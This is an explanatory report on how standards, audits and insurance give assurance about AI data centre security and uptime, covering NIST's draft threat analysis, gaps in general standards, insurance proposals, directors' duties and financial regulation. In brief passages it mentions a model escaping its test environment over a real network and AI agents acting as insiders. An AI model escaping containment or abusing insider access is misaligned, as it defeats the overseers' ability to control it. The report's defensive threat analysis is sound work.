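# Standards, audits and insurance for the security and uptime of AI data centres

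## AI data centres and how standards, audits and insurance work together

An AI data centre is a facility whose main purpose is to train or run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. The biggest hold computing equipment worth billions of dollars, along with the models that developers have trained on it. Most people with money in a data centre will never visit it and would learn little from a visit, so they rely on outsiders for proof that it is secure and will keep running. Standards bodies set requirements, auditors check whether a facility meets them, and insurers agree to cover some of the losses that still occur. As of December 2026, no single standard covers the security and uptime of a whole AI data centre, so anyone who wants proof has to piece it together from partial standards, some in force and others still drafts.

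### The parts of an AI data centre

The specialised chips are accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic of training and running models. Older data centres mostly did not use them. *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, an article from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a US trade body, describes those facilities as rooms of general-purpose servers with ordinary air cooling and networks that carried 10 to 40 gigabits a second. An AI data centre packs accelerators densely and wires them together so that thousands can work on one model at once.

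*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two layers of this internal network. Links such as NVLink connect the accelerators inside one rack, and a second high-speed network connects the racks. In most large training runs, the accelerators must wait for one another at every step, so one faulty part can delay the entire job.

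The same draft sorts the computers into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, and the storage zone holds the training data and the models. Users and outside systems connect through the access zone, where they have to prove who they are. Administrators run everything else from the management zone.

A thief would target storage because it holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Storage also holds checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training so that work can restart after a failure. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary of the NIST draft by the law firm Wiley, notes that resilience now depends on checkpoints and on software that routes work around broken machines, as well as on durable hardware. Frequent checkpoints make a training run easier to recover, but each one is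 another copy of the model to guard.

Administrators use the management plane to configure, update and control the machines. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board that lets an administrator restart the machine or replace its built-in software remotely. Guo and Tomlinson include threats to this controller in their analysis. An intruder with full control of the management plane can often read, alter or stop the work in the other zones without visiting the site.

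Industrial equipment surrounds the computers in an AI data centre. It includes transformers, batteries, standby generators, pumps, chillers, and pipes that carry coolant to the racks. Operational technology, meaning the control systems for power, cooling, fire protection and doors, keeps this equipment working. An attacker who stops the pumps can halt a training run without a password for any server. The people who work in the data centre include guards, administrators, technicians who replace failed parts, and visiting engineers from suppliers.

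Guo and Tomlinson's draft, whose public comment period closed on 25 September 2026, covers the computers in a data centre. It explicitly leaves the site perimeter, the building, the operational technology, the supply chain and the staff to a companion effort, which is a large omission for anyone who wants proof about a whole site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank paper, treats the facilities that train the most advanced models as a distinct class of infrastructure because the hardware, the weights, the developer's algorithms and the training data put so much value in one place. It focuses on attacks by capable states and sophisticated insiders, who may already have access to the building.

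### Who owns which part

Five parties can have a stake in one facility. The division below is typical, but contracts vary a great deal.

| Party | What it usually owns or runs | What it needs proof of |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Land, building, often the grid connection | Tenants' insurance and their safe use of power and cooling |
| Operator | Daily running of the site, guards, operational technology | Sound construction, trustworthy contractors |
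| Chip owner | Accelerators, servers, internal network | Steady power and cooling, fire protection, control over who reaches the racks |
| Model developer | Weights, checkpoints, training code and data | Protection of storage and the management plane, few lost days of training |
| Application customer | The data it sends to a model, and the business that depends on the answers | Confidential handling of that data, a service that stays up |

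One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs accelerators, runs data centres, trains models and sells applications, so it can handle much of the proof internally until a customer or an insurer asks for it. Elsewhere the roles may be split among five firms linked by a chain of contracts, and then no single firm can vouch for everything. A landlord can show good records for the doors and the generators, but it probably has no administrator account on the servers and doesn't know who does. The chip owner can answer for the management plane but may never have seen a generator tested. A developer who rents the machines needs evidence from both firms and has to check that together it covers the whole facility.

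Who owns what also determines which disasters matter to whom. If a thief copies the model weights, the chips still work, so a bank that has lent money against the chips may care little. After a fire that destroys the chips, the developer still has the weights if it keeps a copy elsewhere. The bank and the developer will therefore want different documents when they ask whether the site is "secure".

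### Standard, audit, report, certificate, policy

All these parties want assurance, which is justified confidence, usually from an independent examination, that a stated claim is true. Assurance comes in several forms, which buyers often confuse. In a hypothetical case, a group of hospitals wants to rent accelerators to train a model on patients' scans, and the operator promises that only authorised staff can enter the server room.

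A **standard** is a published set of requirements. Each specific safeguard in it is called a control. For example, a control might require the operator to withdraw a leaver's access within one working day. The hospitals can learn from the standard what the operator should do, but not whether the operator does it.

An **audit** is a check of evidence against the standard. For example, an auditor compares the names of the forty people who left the operator last year with the door system's records, and finds two badges that still worked nine days after their owners had left. This is strong evidence about those people, those doors and that year, weaker evidence about next year, and no evidence about a second building that the auditor did not visit.

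An **attestation report** is an accountant's opinion on an organisation's description of its controls. The best-known kind is SOC 2, a format from the American accountancy profession. If the report covers how the controls worked over a period, the hospitals can read the description, the auditor's tests and the findings on the two late badges, and decide how much nine days matters. The opinion may be favourable despite the late badges. The hospitals need to check the description carefully, because the operator writes it and the auditor does not test systems outside the boundary it sets.

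A **certificate** is a statement by an accredited body that a facility or organisation meets a standard. It is usually a page or two long and gives a name, a scope and an expiry date, but not the auditor's detailed findings. DCAI, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation, which runs AI infrastructure, has announced that it holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An independent firm awarded it after auditing DCAI's processes, policies and controls. The certificate is evidence of an orderly security programme, but organisations choose many of their ISO/IEC 27001 controls based on their own risks, so two holders can have very different defences. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the certificate alone which attackers DCAI could stop.

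Buyers can misread what a certificate covers. In January 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) gave its data-centre "Mark of Trust" to BK Gulf, a building contractor, against the availability and protection requirements of the standard ISO/IEC 22237-1. The award covers the contractor's systems for engineering, buying and building, and BK Gulf's manager stressed that it was not for a single project. Someone who buys a data centre from BK Gulf therefore learns something useful about the builder, but not whether the generators in that particular building will start.

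An **insurance policy** is a contract in which an insurer promises, for a premium, to pay for specified losses up to a limit. The hospitals can learn from it that the operator would have money after certain events, but not that the doors are good, since the insurer may have charged more for bad ones. The money may not reach the hospitals either, because the insurer pays the policyholder. Wood (2026) points out in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* that an outage seldom triggers a policy that pays only after physical damage. An operator whose server room is down for a week without such damage may therefore be unable to claim on a valid policy.

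### The loop that AIUC proposes

So far, standards, audits and insurance are separate products from separate sellers. *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a July 2025 essay by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, argues for linking them. The three had founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Fortune (2025), Kvist had been an early product hire at the AI developer Anthropic, Dattani had led insurance work at the consultancy McKinsey and then helped run METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business.

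Their loop begins with the insurer, which loses money if the facility fails and so has a reason to care how the operator runs it. The insurer makes a standard a condition of cover. An auditor checks whether the operator meets it, and the insurer uses the result to set the price or refuse cover. The operator can then lower its premium by fixing what the auditor found. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview that shares the essay's title, Kvist and Dattani describe the audits as periodic. The loop depends on this, because a price based on an old audit gives the operator no reason to keep its controls in order.

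A good audit can lower an operator's insurance premium, which gives the operator a financial reason to keep its controls working. In a hypothetical example, a policy has a limit of $100 million, and before any audit the insurer estimates a 2% chance of a total loss each year. The expected loss is 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million a year, and the premium has to be higher than that. If the audit goes well and the insurer lowers its estimate to 1%, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the insurer can cut the premium by about $1 million a year. That saving would more than cover a safeguard that costs $300,000 a year.

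Everything depends on the two percentages, though. Insurers have long records of fires. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that they lack the data on how often AI losses happen and how large they are, which all pricing needs. AIUC's founders reply that insurers can partly make up for this with simulations and staged attacks, and can leave customers with a share of each loss so that they stay careful. The reply is reasonable, but a staged attack measures how well a defence holds, not how often a serious attacker will come. Whether the loop makes facilities safer in practice is a separate and harder question.

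*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, bases its case partly on history. It credits the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped to found in 1752, with rewarding safer building and punishing reckless building. When electric wiring brought a new kind of fire in the 1890s, American insurers paid for the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark still appears on appliances. All three writers have a commercial interest in the argument, since Dattani and Kvist run AIUC, which has a product to sell, and Trout consults for it.

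### What the essay wants for data centres

Besides discounts for good behaviour, the essay calls for data centre insurance above $10 billion against risks such as stolen model weights, with a government backstop under which the state would pay losses above what private insurers cover. Private insurers would bear the first $10 billion or more, which would give them a reason to inspect. They would lose that reason if the government paid from the first dollar. The founders concede that no insurer can make good a loss on the scale of human extinction, and they limit their claim to smaller catastrophes.

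Ten billion dollars is a lot to ask for a risk with so little history. Insurers already struggle to cover the ordinary risks of data centres. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus, the kind that the largest cloud companies build, may be uninsured. Separately from AIUC, CSIS also supports a backstop. It recommends that Congress prepare one in stages for AI losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that combines private insurance with public limits on liability for nuclear accidents. It also recommends that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against auditable standards.

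The essay also calls for an auditable standard for Security Levels 4 and 5, the top two levels of a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND, which grades protection by the strongest attacker a system could plausibly stop. An auditable standard needs requirements that an auditor can test, such as a rule that no one person may export the weights alone, rather than a broad goal such as "safe from a foreign intelligence service". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published after the essay, makes some progress by setting out a Security Level 5 design that, in RAND's view, builders could construct today with proven technology. However, the design is for sites that run finished models, and it is still some way from a list of requirements with a test for each.

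Finally, the essay recommends auditing the whole build, from the construction of the site onwards. This is roughly where the NIST draft stops. The practical argument for starting this early is that an inspector will struggle to find a device hidden during construction once the walls are closed and the racks are full. Insurers may be well placed to require such audits. Thomas Lillelund, chief executive of the insurer Allianz Commercial, said in a press release that comprehensive cover had become a prerequisite for financing many large AI projects (Allianz Commercial, 2026). His company sells such cover, but if he is right, insurers can set conditions during the design stage, when changes are cheap.

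These are all still proposals. AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents, and Konrad (2025) likened its certificate to SOC 2. The Latent Space podcast's September 2026 interview with Kvist was subtitled "Backing Agents you can Sue". The company does not appear to have published a standard for data centres.

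## Why boards, lenders and customers ask for outside proof

Boards, lenders, customers and regulators asked for outside proof about computing long before AIUC proposed to tie it to insurance. More money is now at stake. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Landlords and chip owners borrow against such commitments.

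### Directors of the operator

After a theft or a long outage, shareholders of the company that ran the site can sue its directors on the company's behalf. In the United States, Delaware law usually matters most because most of the largest public companies are incorporated there.

The duty to oversee major risks takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that had made illegal payments to doctors. In a 1996 ruling on a settlement in the company's case, a Delaware judge wrote that directors must make sure information about serious problems reaches them. The state's Supreme Court set the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and controlling such risks, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and they seldom can.

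Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company, sued its directors after Russian state hackers hid malicious code in its updates. Thousands of customers had installed those updates by the time the attack came to light in 2020. According to the complaint, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the preceding two years. A Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022. The board had given the subject to two committees, and the judge held that their poor reporting did not amount to bad faith. He also doubted that directors should be liable for a crime by outsiders when the company itself had broken no law. If a data centre operator lost a customer's model weights to a foreign intelligence service, its shareholders would face much the same difficulty in holding directors liable.

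The directors of Blue Bell Creameries fared worse after listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people in 2015. They pointed out that the company had followed food-safety rules and that outsiders had monitored its plants for contamination. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit against them proceed because the board had no committee, schedule or process of its own for overseeing food safety, the central risk for an ice cream maker. Security and uptime are about as central to a company that only runs data centres, so its directors would be unwise to assume that a certificate held by the security manager counts as board oversight.

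An independent report can still help directors a good deal. A Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. Directors therefore want a detailed report with findings they can discuss, minute and use to set the repair budget. If shareholders sue later, those minutes are evidence that a system existed and that the board paid attention to it.

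The report protects directors only on matters within its scope. If the auditor tested the office network but not the controllers on the servers, the directors cannot rely on the report after an intruder gets in through a controller. A critical report can also hurt them. Suppose an auditor finds in March that 300 former contractors can still log in to the management plane, the board never discusses it, and a thief uses one of those accounts in October. Shareholders' lawyers can often obtain board papers, and the report would be their best evidence that the directors knew about the problem. Even a good report does not protect the company itself from a customer's claim for breach of contract.

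The evidence from 2026 of claims against directors over data-centre investments is thin so far, and it has little to do with security. In *Data center bets put directors and officers in the firing line*, Snape (2026) interviewed Anthony Manna of the insurance broker Jencap, who thinks the industry overlooks directors' and officers' insurance, which pays for directors' legal defence and settlements. According to the article, claims could arise if management backed a project on weak assumptions, hid serious development risks from investors, or reacted badly when power, permits or demand fell through. Manna is warning about what might happen, and his firm arranges this type of insurance.

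In January 2026, Reuters reported that bondholders had sued Oracle and some of its leaders, alleging that the company had not disclosed how much more it would have to borrow for AI infrastructure. The suit is about disclosure to investors, not the Caremark duty of directors to oversee the company, and a security certificate would be almost no help in defending against it. An engineer's report on when the grid connection would be ready might help in a dispute about a delayed site.

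### Directors of the customer

A company that rents accelerators, or builds a product on a model that someone else runs, risks losing business during an outage and customers' trust after a leak. It can usually recover little of this from the supplier. Cloud contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees, and compensate for outages with credits against future bills. For example, a retailer might pay $2 million a year for computing and lose $9 million when its ordering system stops for three days. Under a cap of one year's fees, the retailer would bear at least $7 million of that loss, and in practice it might get only the credits.

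The customer's directors therefore need the proof before they sign. Their staff will typically ask for a SOC 2 report, a summary of recent penetration tests, a history of outages and evidence of the supplier's insurance. The staff use these documents to choose between suppliers, bargain for prompt notice of incidents and decide whether to pay for a backup supplier. The directors rarely read the documents themselves, and the law does not expect them to. Their job is to make sure somebody competent has done so and has told them about the worst gaps.

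Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, advises executives who buy AI services to find out who did an assessment, whether the assessors had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments, but the advice takes little effort to follow. For data centres, the omissions matter most, because a software vendor's report may cover neither the cloud company's servers nor the landlord's generators.

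### Lenders and bond investors

The developer of a large data centre usually sets up a separate company that owns only that site, and the lenders agree to be repaid only from that company's income and assets. If the building burns down or the tenant leaves, the lenders can lose the money they lent, because they cannot pursue the parent company for the shortfall.

Loan terms address the risk of fire by requiring insurance. The borrower must maintain the agreed cover, arrange for the insurer to pay claims to the lenders first, and send proof at each renewal. Letting the cover lapse is usually a default, even if nothing has gone wrong at the site. Standard cover leaves gaps, most obviously for outages without physical damage, so lenders also hire insurance advisers to tell them which uninsured losses could affect repayment.

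Lenders rely on an independent engineer to assess the risk that the site will be late or never work as promised. Before the loan closes, the engineer reviews the design, the power supply, the budget and the schedule. During construction the borrower draws the loan in instalments, and each time the engineer confirms that the builder has done the work the borrower wants money for. Without the engineer's signature, the lenders can withhold the next instalment. At the end of construction, the engineer reviews the power and cooling tests.

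Outages affect lenders by reducing the rental income that repays their loans. Suppose a site earns $130 million a year after running costs and owes its lenders $100 million a year in interest and repayments, so its income is 1.3 times its debt payments. The loan terms let the owners take profits only while this ratio is at least 1.2. If a bad year of outages leaves the landlord owing its tenants $15 million in credits, the ratio falls to 1.15 and the owners' profit has to stay in a locked account. If the outages last long enough for the main tenant to end its lease, the lenders may lose much more. Stolen model weights would hurt the lenders mainly if the theft ruined the tenant.

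Most bond investors cannot send an engineer to the site, so they depend on the offering document and a credit rating. US insurers have become important investors in data-centre debt, which they buy with customers' premiums. Lucas (2026), in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*, cites a Financial Times report that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, is reviewing these holdings. Many of the projects received investment-grade ratings while still under construction.

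According to Financial Times sources, the review will look at whether the tenants can pay, how easily they can leave their leases, and whether the construction companies have a history of delays and overruns. The ratings are mostly private, but insurers must file them with the NAIC, and the ratings determine how much capital an insurer must hold against the investment. Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to challenge and override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches. The NAIC has said only that it reviews many kinds of investment, including data centres, as part of its ongoing work.

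The review's list of topics does not include security. Security could still affect the review through the leases, because a tenant who can leave after repeated outages or a serious breach is a less reliable source of rent than one who must stay. An analyst who considered this risk would want to see evidence about the facility's controls as well as the tenant's accounts. It is unclear whether the NAIC's analysts consider it.

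Banks are trying to pass on some of the risk. Beinsure's *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, describes preliminary talks between HSBC and insurers about cover that would pay the bank if borrowers defaulted. Barclays was exploring protection for more than $10 billion of AI-related debt, and Deutsche Bank had considered a deal involving €2 billion of loans. The broker WTW reports that some credit insurers are already close to their limits for data centre risk. Such an insurer can be selective and will probably want to see the engineer's report before it takes on a share of the loan's risk.

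### Financial regulators

Banking regulators worry that many banks may depend on the same few data centres, a risk that no single bank can see. If one data centre fails, payments could stop at every bank that relies on it at the same time. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia, a bank or insurer can outsource its computing but remains responsible for it. The three differ in how much direct power the regulator has over the supplier.

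| | European Union | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), applicable since January 2025 | Outsourcing policy of the Prudential Regulation Authority, in force since March 2022 | Standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025 |
| Who answers for outsourced computing | The firm's management body | The board, and named senior managers personally | The board |
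| Weight of a certificate or audit report | Useful, but for critical services the firm cannot rely on it alone indefinitely | Useful, but the firm must judge whether it covers enough | The firm's internal auditors must assess it before relying on it, under the older standard CPS 234 |
| Power over the supplier | EU authorities oversee suppliers that they designate as critical | Regulators oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates | Access through the firm's contract with the supplier |

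Under DORA, a bank must keep a register of all its contracts for computing services and give it to its regulator. For critical services, the contract must give the bank and the regulator the right to enter and inspect. The EU authorities used the registers to see where many firms depended on one supplier, and in November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical. The list includes the large cloud companies and also Equinix and Digital Realty, whose main business is data-centre buildings. An EU supervisor can therefore question some landlords directly, while an Australian supervisor would have to go through a bank's contract.

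In practice, a bank's lawyers will insist on inspection rights and a plan for moving the work elsewhere. The bank will accept a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate as a start, then ask about whatever it leaves out. Several banks may share the cost of one auditor, which spares the operator near-identical visits. These arrangements do not decide who bears the loss from an outage. Wood found that three prudential regulators had each given a different answer on data-centre outages, and that none had said who pays when a facility goes down.

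### The White House accord

The most prominent US call for outside auditors in 2026 came from the White House. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding.

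The accord set no dates, so the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for each company to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. As Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing an engagement letter on 31 December.

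The accord as written does not cover data-centre security. The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, commits the companies to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models". Cybersecurity appears alongside biological and chemical threats as an area in which a model might do harm, and the companies promise that their models will not hack other people's systems. Most data-centre security instead protects the model and the machines from outsiders and dishonest staff, and the four layers contain nothing about stolen weights, guards, power or uptime.

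There is some overlap, because a model that escapes its test environment does so over a real network, and an auditor might reasonably examine how well the facility isolates its machines. The companies will also write their own minimum standards and could include the facility in them. But nobody could enforce that under the accord, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which run data centres for several of these developers, did not sign. A lender who receives one of these auditors' reports in 2027 should not treat it as evidence about the facility.

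Even the reports on models may be hard to compare. Desai complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding specialist and another the firm that helped design its controls, and both would have kept the promise.

### Whether boards are buying safety or legal cover

The objection that boards buy certificates more for legal cover than for safety has considerable merit. The company under audit normally picks the auditor, pays the fee and sets the scope. One concern in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the accord, is that auditors who do the work properly can lose business to those who don't.

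Delaware law gives boards little reason to buy a thorough audit. In a Caremark case, the court asks whether the board had an oversight system and paid attention to it, and the SolarWinds directors avoided liability even though theirs was poor. A board that cared only about its own liability could buy the cheapest respectable audit, discuss it briefly each year and do nothing more. It might even prefer a narrow audit, because findings that never reach the board cannot be used later to show that the directors knew about a problem. For a similar reason, some companies have their lawyers commission security reviews, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court.

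The objection is strongest against a bare certificate. Once a board has a detailed report, protecting itself legally mostly means making the site safer, because directors put themselves at legal risk by ignoring a known fault. Lenders and customers care about their own money rather than the directors' legal position. Lenders can refuse to release a loan instalment, and customers can take their business elsewhere. An audit is therefore more likely to change something at the site if a lender or large customer helped set its scope than if the operator ordered it for its own files.

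A customer unsure whether an operator wanted only the certificate can ask for a list of the controls that failed in the last audit and the date the operator fixed each one. An operator that wanted only the certificate will probably struggle to provide the dates.

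## Security standards for the computers inside an AI data centre

An operator can pass every control in an audit and still protect its models badly if the audit's standard suits another kind of facility. Three documents from 2026 address this problem. The Foundation for American Innovation compared general security standards with the needs of a training site, NIST published a draft threat analysis, and ETSI, a European standards body, issued requirements for the machines. None of them comes with a certification scheme.

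### What needs protecting, and from whom

Model weights are valuable and easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in under three minutes. If the operator capped all outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the copy would take more than 18 days, giving security staff a fair chance of noticing. Guo and Tomlinson mention such caps as an option for high-security sites. Caps are awkward for developers who train one model across several sites, because those sites must exchange huge amounts of data.

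Training data and code are also worth stealing. Good data is expensive to collect, and if it includes patients' records, privacy law restricts who may see it. The code can show a competitor which methods worked, saving it many costly experiments.

A training run has integrity if the finished model comes from the data, code and settings its developer chose. An attacker who alters the training data or a checkpoint can spoil the model while the run appears to finish normally. Faulty chips can do similar damage by accident. A chip that passed its factory tests can give a wrong answer without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google guards against this with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy, according to Guo and Tomlinson. An investigator who finds strange results may struggle to tell whether sabotage or a faulty chip caused them.

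Where several customers share a site, each needs protection from the others. Operators sometimes divide one accelerator among several customers, and if the system doesn't clear the memory after one job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Guo and Tomlinson also describe a three-way "trust dilemma", in which each party depends on others whose systems it can't inspect. For example, a hospital that sends scans to a model on rented machines wants nobody else to see the scans, the model's owner wants nobody to copy the weights, and the operator wants neither of them to run malicious code.

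Some attackers do not need to break in. A competitor can send a model a great many questions and train a cheaper imitation on the answers, a practice called distillation, without access to the weights. Employees and contractors already have access, and Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too, since agents act on their own inside the system. Other attacks come through suppliers. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components of PyTorch, a widely used AI library.

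### Six gaps in the general standards

Most operators rely on general security standards. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls, counting optional enhancements. SP 800-53B selects three baselines from it, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 leave an organisation more freedom to choose its controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes lists of controls for cloud services and AI.

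The Foundation for American Innovation compared these standards, and several others from NIST, with a data centre that one company owns and uses alone to train the most advanced models. The analysis does not cover shared sites or sites that mainly run finished models. It found that many of the existing controls still apply and are a necessary foundation, but that the standards were not designed for training clusters and have six main gaps.

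Ordinary network security relies on firewalls that inspect traffic as it enters the building or passes from one part of the network to another. During training, most of the traffic runs between accelerators working on the same job, and the Foundation notes that the networks between them have no points at which to inspect it. Adding such points would be hard. For example, 10,000 accelerators with links of 400 gigabits a second each could together send 4 million gigabits a second, while the largest commercial firewalls handle roughly 1,000 to 2,000. Dividing the network into segments also helps less than usual, because the accelerators in one job all need to reach one another. An intruder on one machine may therefore face few barriers to reaching the others.

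The management plane needs stronger protection than an ordinary administrators' network because one break-in can spread across the whole cluster. A central tool may send firmware and settings to thousands of machines at once, and the baseboard management controller works independently of the operating system. An auditor who samples twenty servers and checks who can log in to their operating systems will therefore learn little about this risk. The Foundation recommends treating the management plane as "Tier 0", a label security teams use for the few systems that would give an attacker control of all the others. In practice, the operator would put it on an isolated network, restrict every route into it and check the suppliers of its firmware.

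Buyers' weak bargaining position leaves a gap in hardware and supply-chain security. A security officer normally asks a supplier hard questions and buys elsewhere if the answers are poor. But only a few companies make the accelerators and network parts that a large cluster needs, so a buyer who has waited months for chips can hardly insist on inspecting their firmware, the software built into each part. Much of this firmware runs before the operating system starts. Guo and Tomlinson point out that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, so wiping an infected server may not remove it.

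A shortage of GPUs often pushes new AI data centres towards less suitable processors that isolate users from one another less well, according to a SecurityWeek report on Lava Labs' ranking of AI data centre risks. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, recommends that governments find out which key components come from China and move their production to more trusted places. That might reduce the risk of deliberate tampering, but it would not fix carelessly written firmware from a trusted country.

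General standards treat backups mainly as protection against loss, so more copies are usually better. With checkpoints, more copies also give a thief more chances. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days makes 2,160 of them, and a thief needs only one good one. A saboteur might instead alter a checkpoint and wait for the operator to restart from it. SP 800-53 does require organisations to protect the confidentiality and integrity of backups, so the gap is partly one of emphasis. But an operator who classes checkpoints as backups may protect them far less than the finished model. The Foundation would treat the systems that store checkpoints as high-privilege.

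Detection and response are hard partly because the usual monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of traffic, and partly because disconnecting a cluster is expensive. An office security team that suspects a break-in disconnects the computer and examines it. If a cluster of 50,000 accelerators rents for $2 per accelerator an hour, disconnecting all of it for three days costs $7.2 million, so managers will be tempted to keep the job running and hope for a false alarm. The Foundation recommends written plans for thefts of weights, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data, which would let managers decide in advance when to disconnect. It also wants common names for such events, which would help insurers too, since they can't count incidents that every company describes differently.

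The remaining gap, physical security, matters most against foreign intelligence services. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals, called emanations, that can reveal something about the data it processes. The Foundation found that data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against them outside classified sites. SP 800-53 has a control for this leakage, PE-19, but none of its three baselines includes it, so an operator could meet even the high baseline without considering emanations. It is unclear how much a spy could learn from outside a building with thousands of machines running at once. For most operators, the management plane is probably a more urgent problem. A separate standard, SL5, is meant to protect against the most capable states.

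A better-written standard could close some of these gaps quickly. Operators already know how to isolate a management network and restrict access to a storage system, so they mainly need a standard that requires them to do so for these assets. But a standard can't usefully require them to inspect traffic between accelerators, because nobody makes the equipment to do it.

### Adapting SP 800-53 with an overlay

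The Foundation recommends overlays instead of a new standard. An overlay is a set of changes that adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. Its writers go through a baseline control by control. They can keep a control, drop it, add another, fill in a value such as a deadline, or explain how it applies to unfamiliar equipment. If a control can't work, they specify a compensating control, which is a different safeguard that reduces the same risk.

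The SP 800-53 control on boundary protection requires an organisation to monitor and control traffic at the important boundaries of a system. An overlay for a training cluster might waive firewall inspection of traffic between accelerators and instead require three things that an auditor could test: that every machine prove its identity and the state of its firmware before joining a job, that the network carry only the connections the job needs, and that all traffic leaving the cluster pass through one closely monitored gateway.

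With this method, auditors would only have to learn the parts that changed, because many US government contractors already have to follow SP 800-53 and NIST publishes procedures for assessing its controls. The new controls, which matter most here, would still need new tests. The Foundation would start from the high baseline, whereas NIST's existing overlay for scientific supercomputers, SP 800-234, starts from the moderate one.

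NIST is working on other overlays, for AI systems rather than data centres. The lawyers Farmer and Abutouq describe these overlays as guidance on implementation. As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published an overlay for AI data centres.

### NIST's draft, SP 800-239

Guo and Tomlinson's draft is a step towards such guidelines. NIST released it on 27 July 2026, after the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST had already analysed the threats to high-performance computing, meaning the supercomputers scientists use for large simulations, so Guo and Tomlinson ask what changes when a similar machine trains or runs AI models.

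Both kinds of facility have the same four zones. In the computing zone, an AI data centre has many more accelerators and uses less precise arithmetic, which is faster and good enough for AI. Its storage zone relies heavily on object storage, which keeps each item whole with a label and suits huge collections of video, text and images. The management zone must do more monitoring and logging because more people use the system and more rules apply to its data.

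The access zone changes most because an AI data centre may answer questions from millions of strangers, while a scientific supercomputer mainly admits researchers with accounts. A gateway receives these requests, sends each to a suitable server and returns the answer. Guo and Tomlinson treat this gateway as a critical point to guard. Attackers can use it to copy a model by distillation, trick the model into revealing private information, or overload it with requests that take a lot of computing to answer. Some of these requests look legitimate individually, so the draft recommends logging both queries and answers and looking for suspicious patterns.

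The comparison with supercomputers works well for the parts they share with AI data centres, such as job scheduling, fast networks and storage. It is less useful for a public service, and the size of AI data centres also limits it. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the newest AI data centres fails daily, and sometimes hourly. A real attack can easily go unnoticed among that many faults.

The draft groups threats and challenges under 14 headings. Many cover the weaknesses described above in firmware, suppliers, insiders, accelerators and shared machines. Others cover the risk that an attacker intercepts traffic between data centres sharing one training run, and AI tools that help attackers exploit newly found flaws faster.

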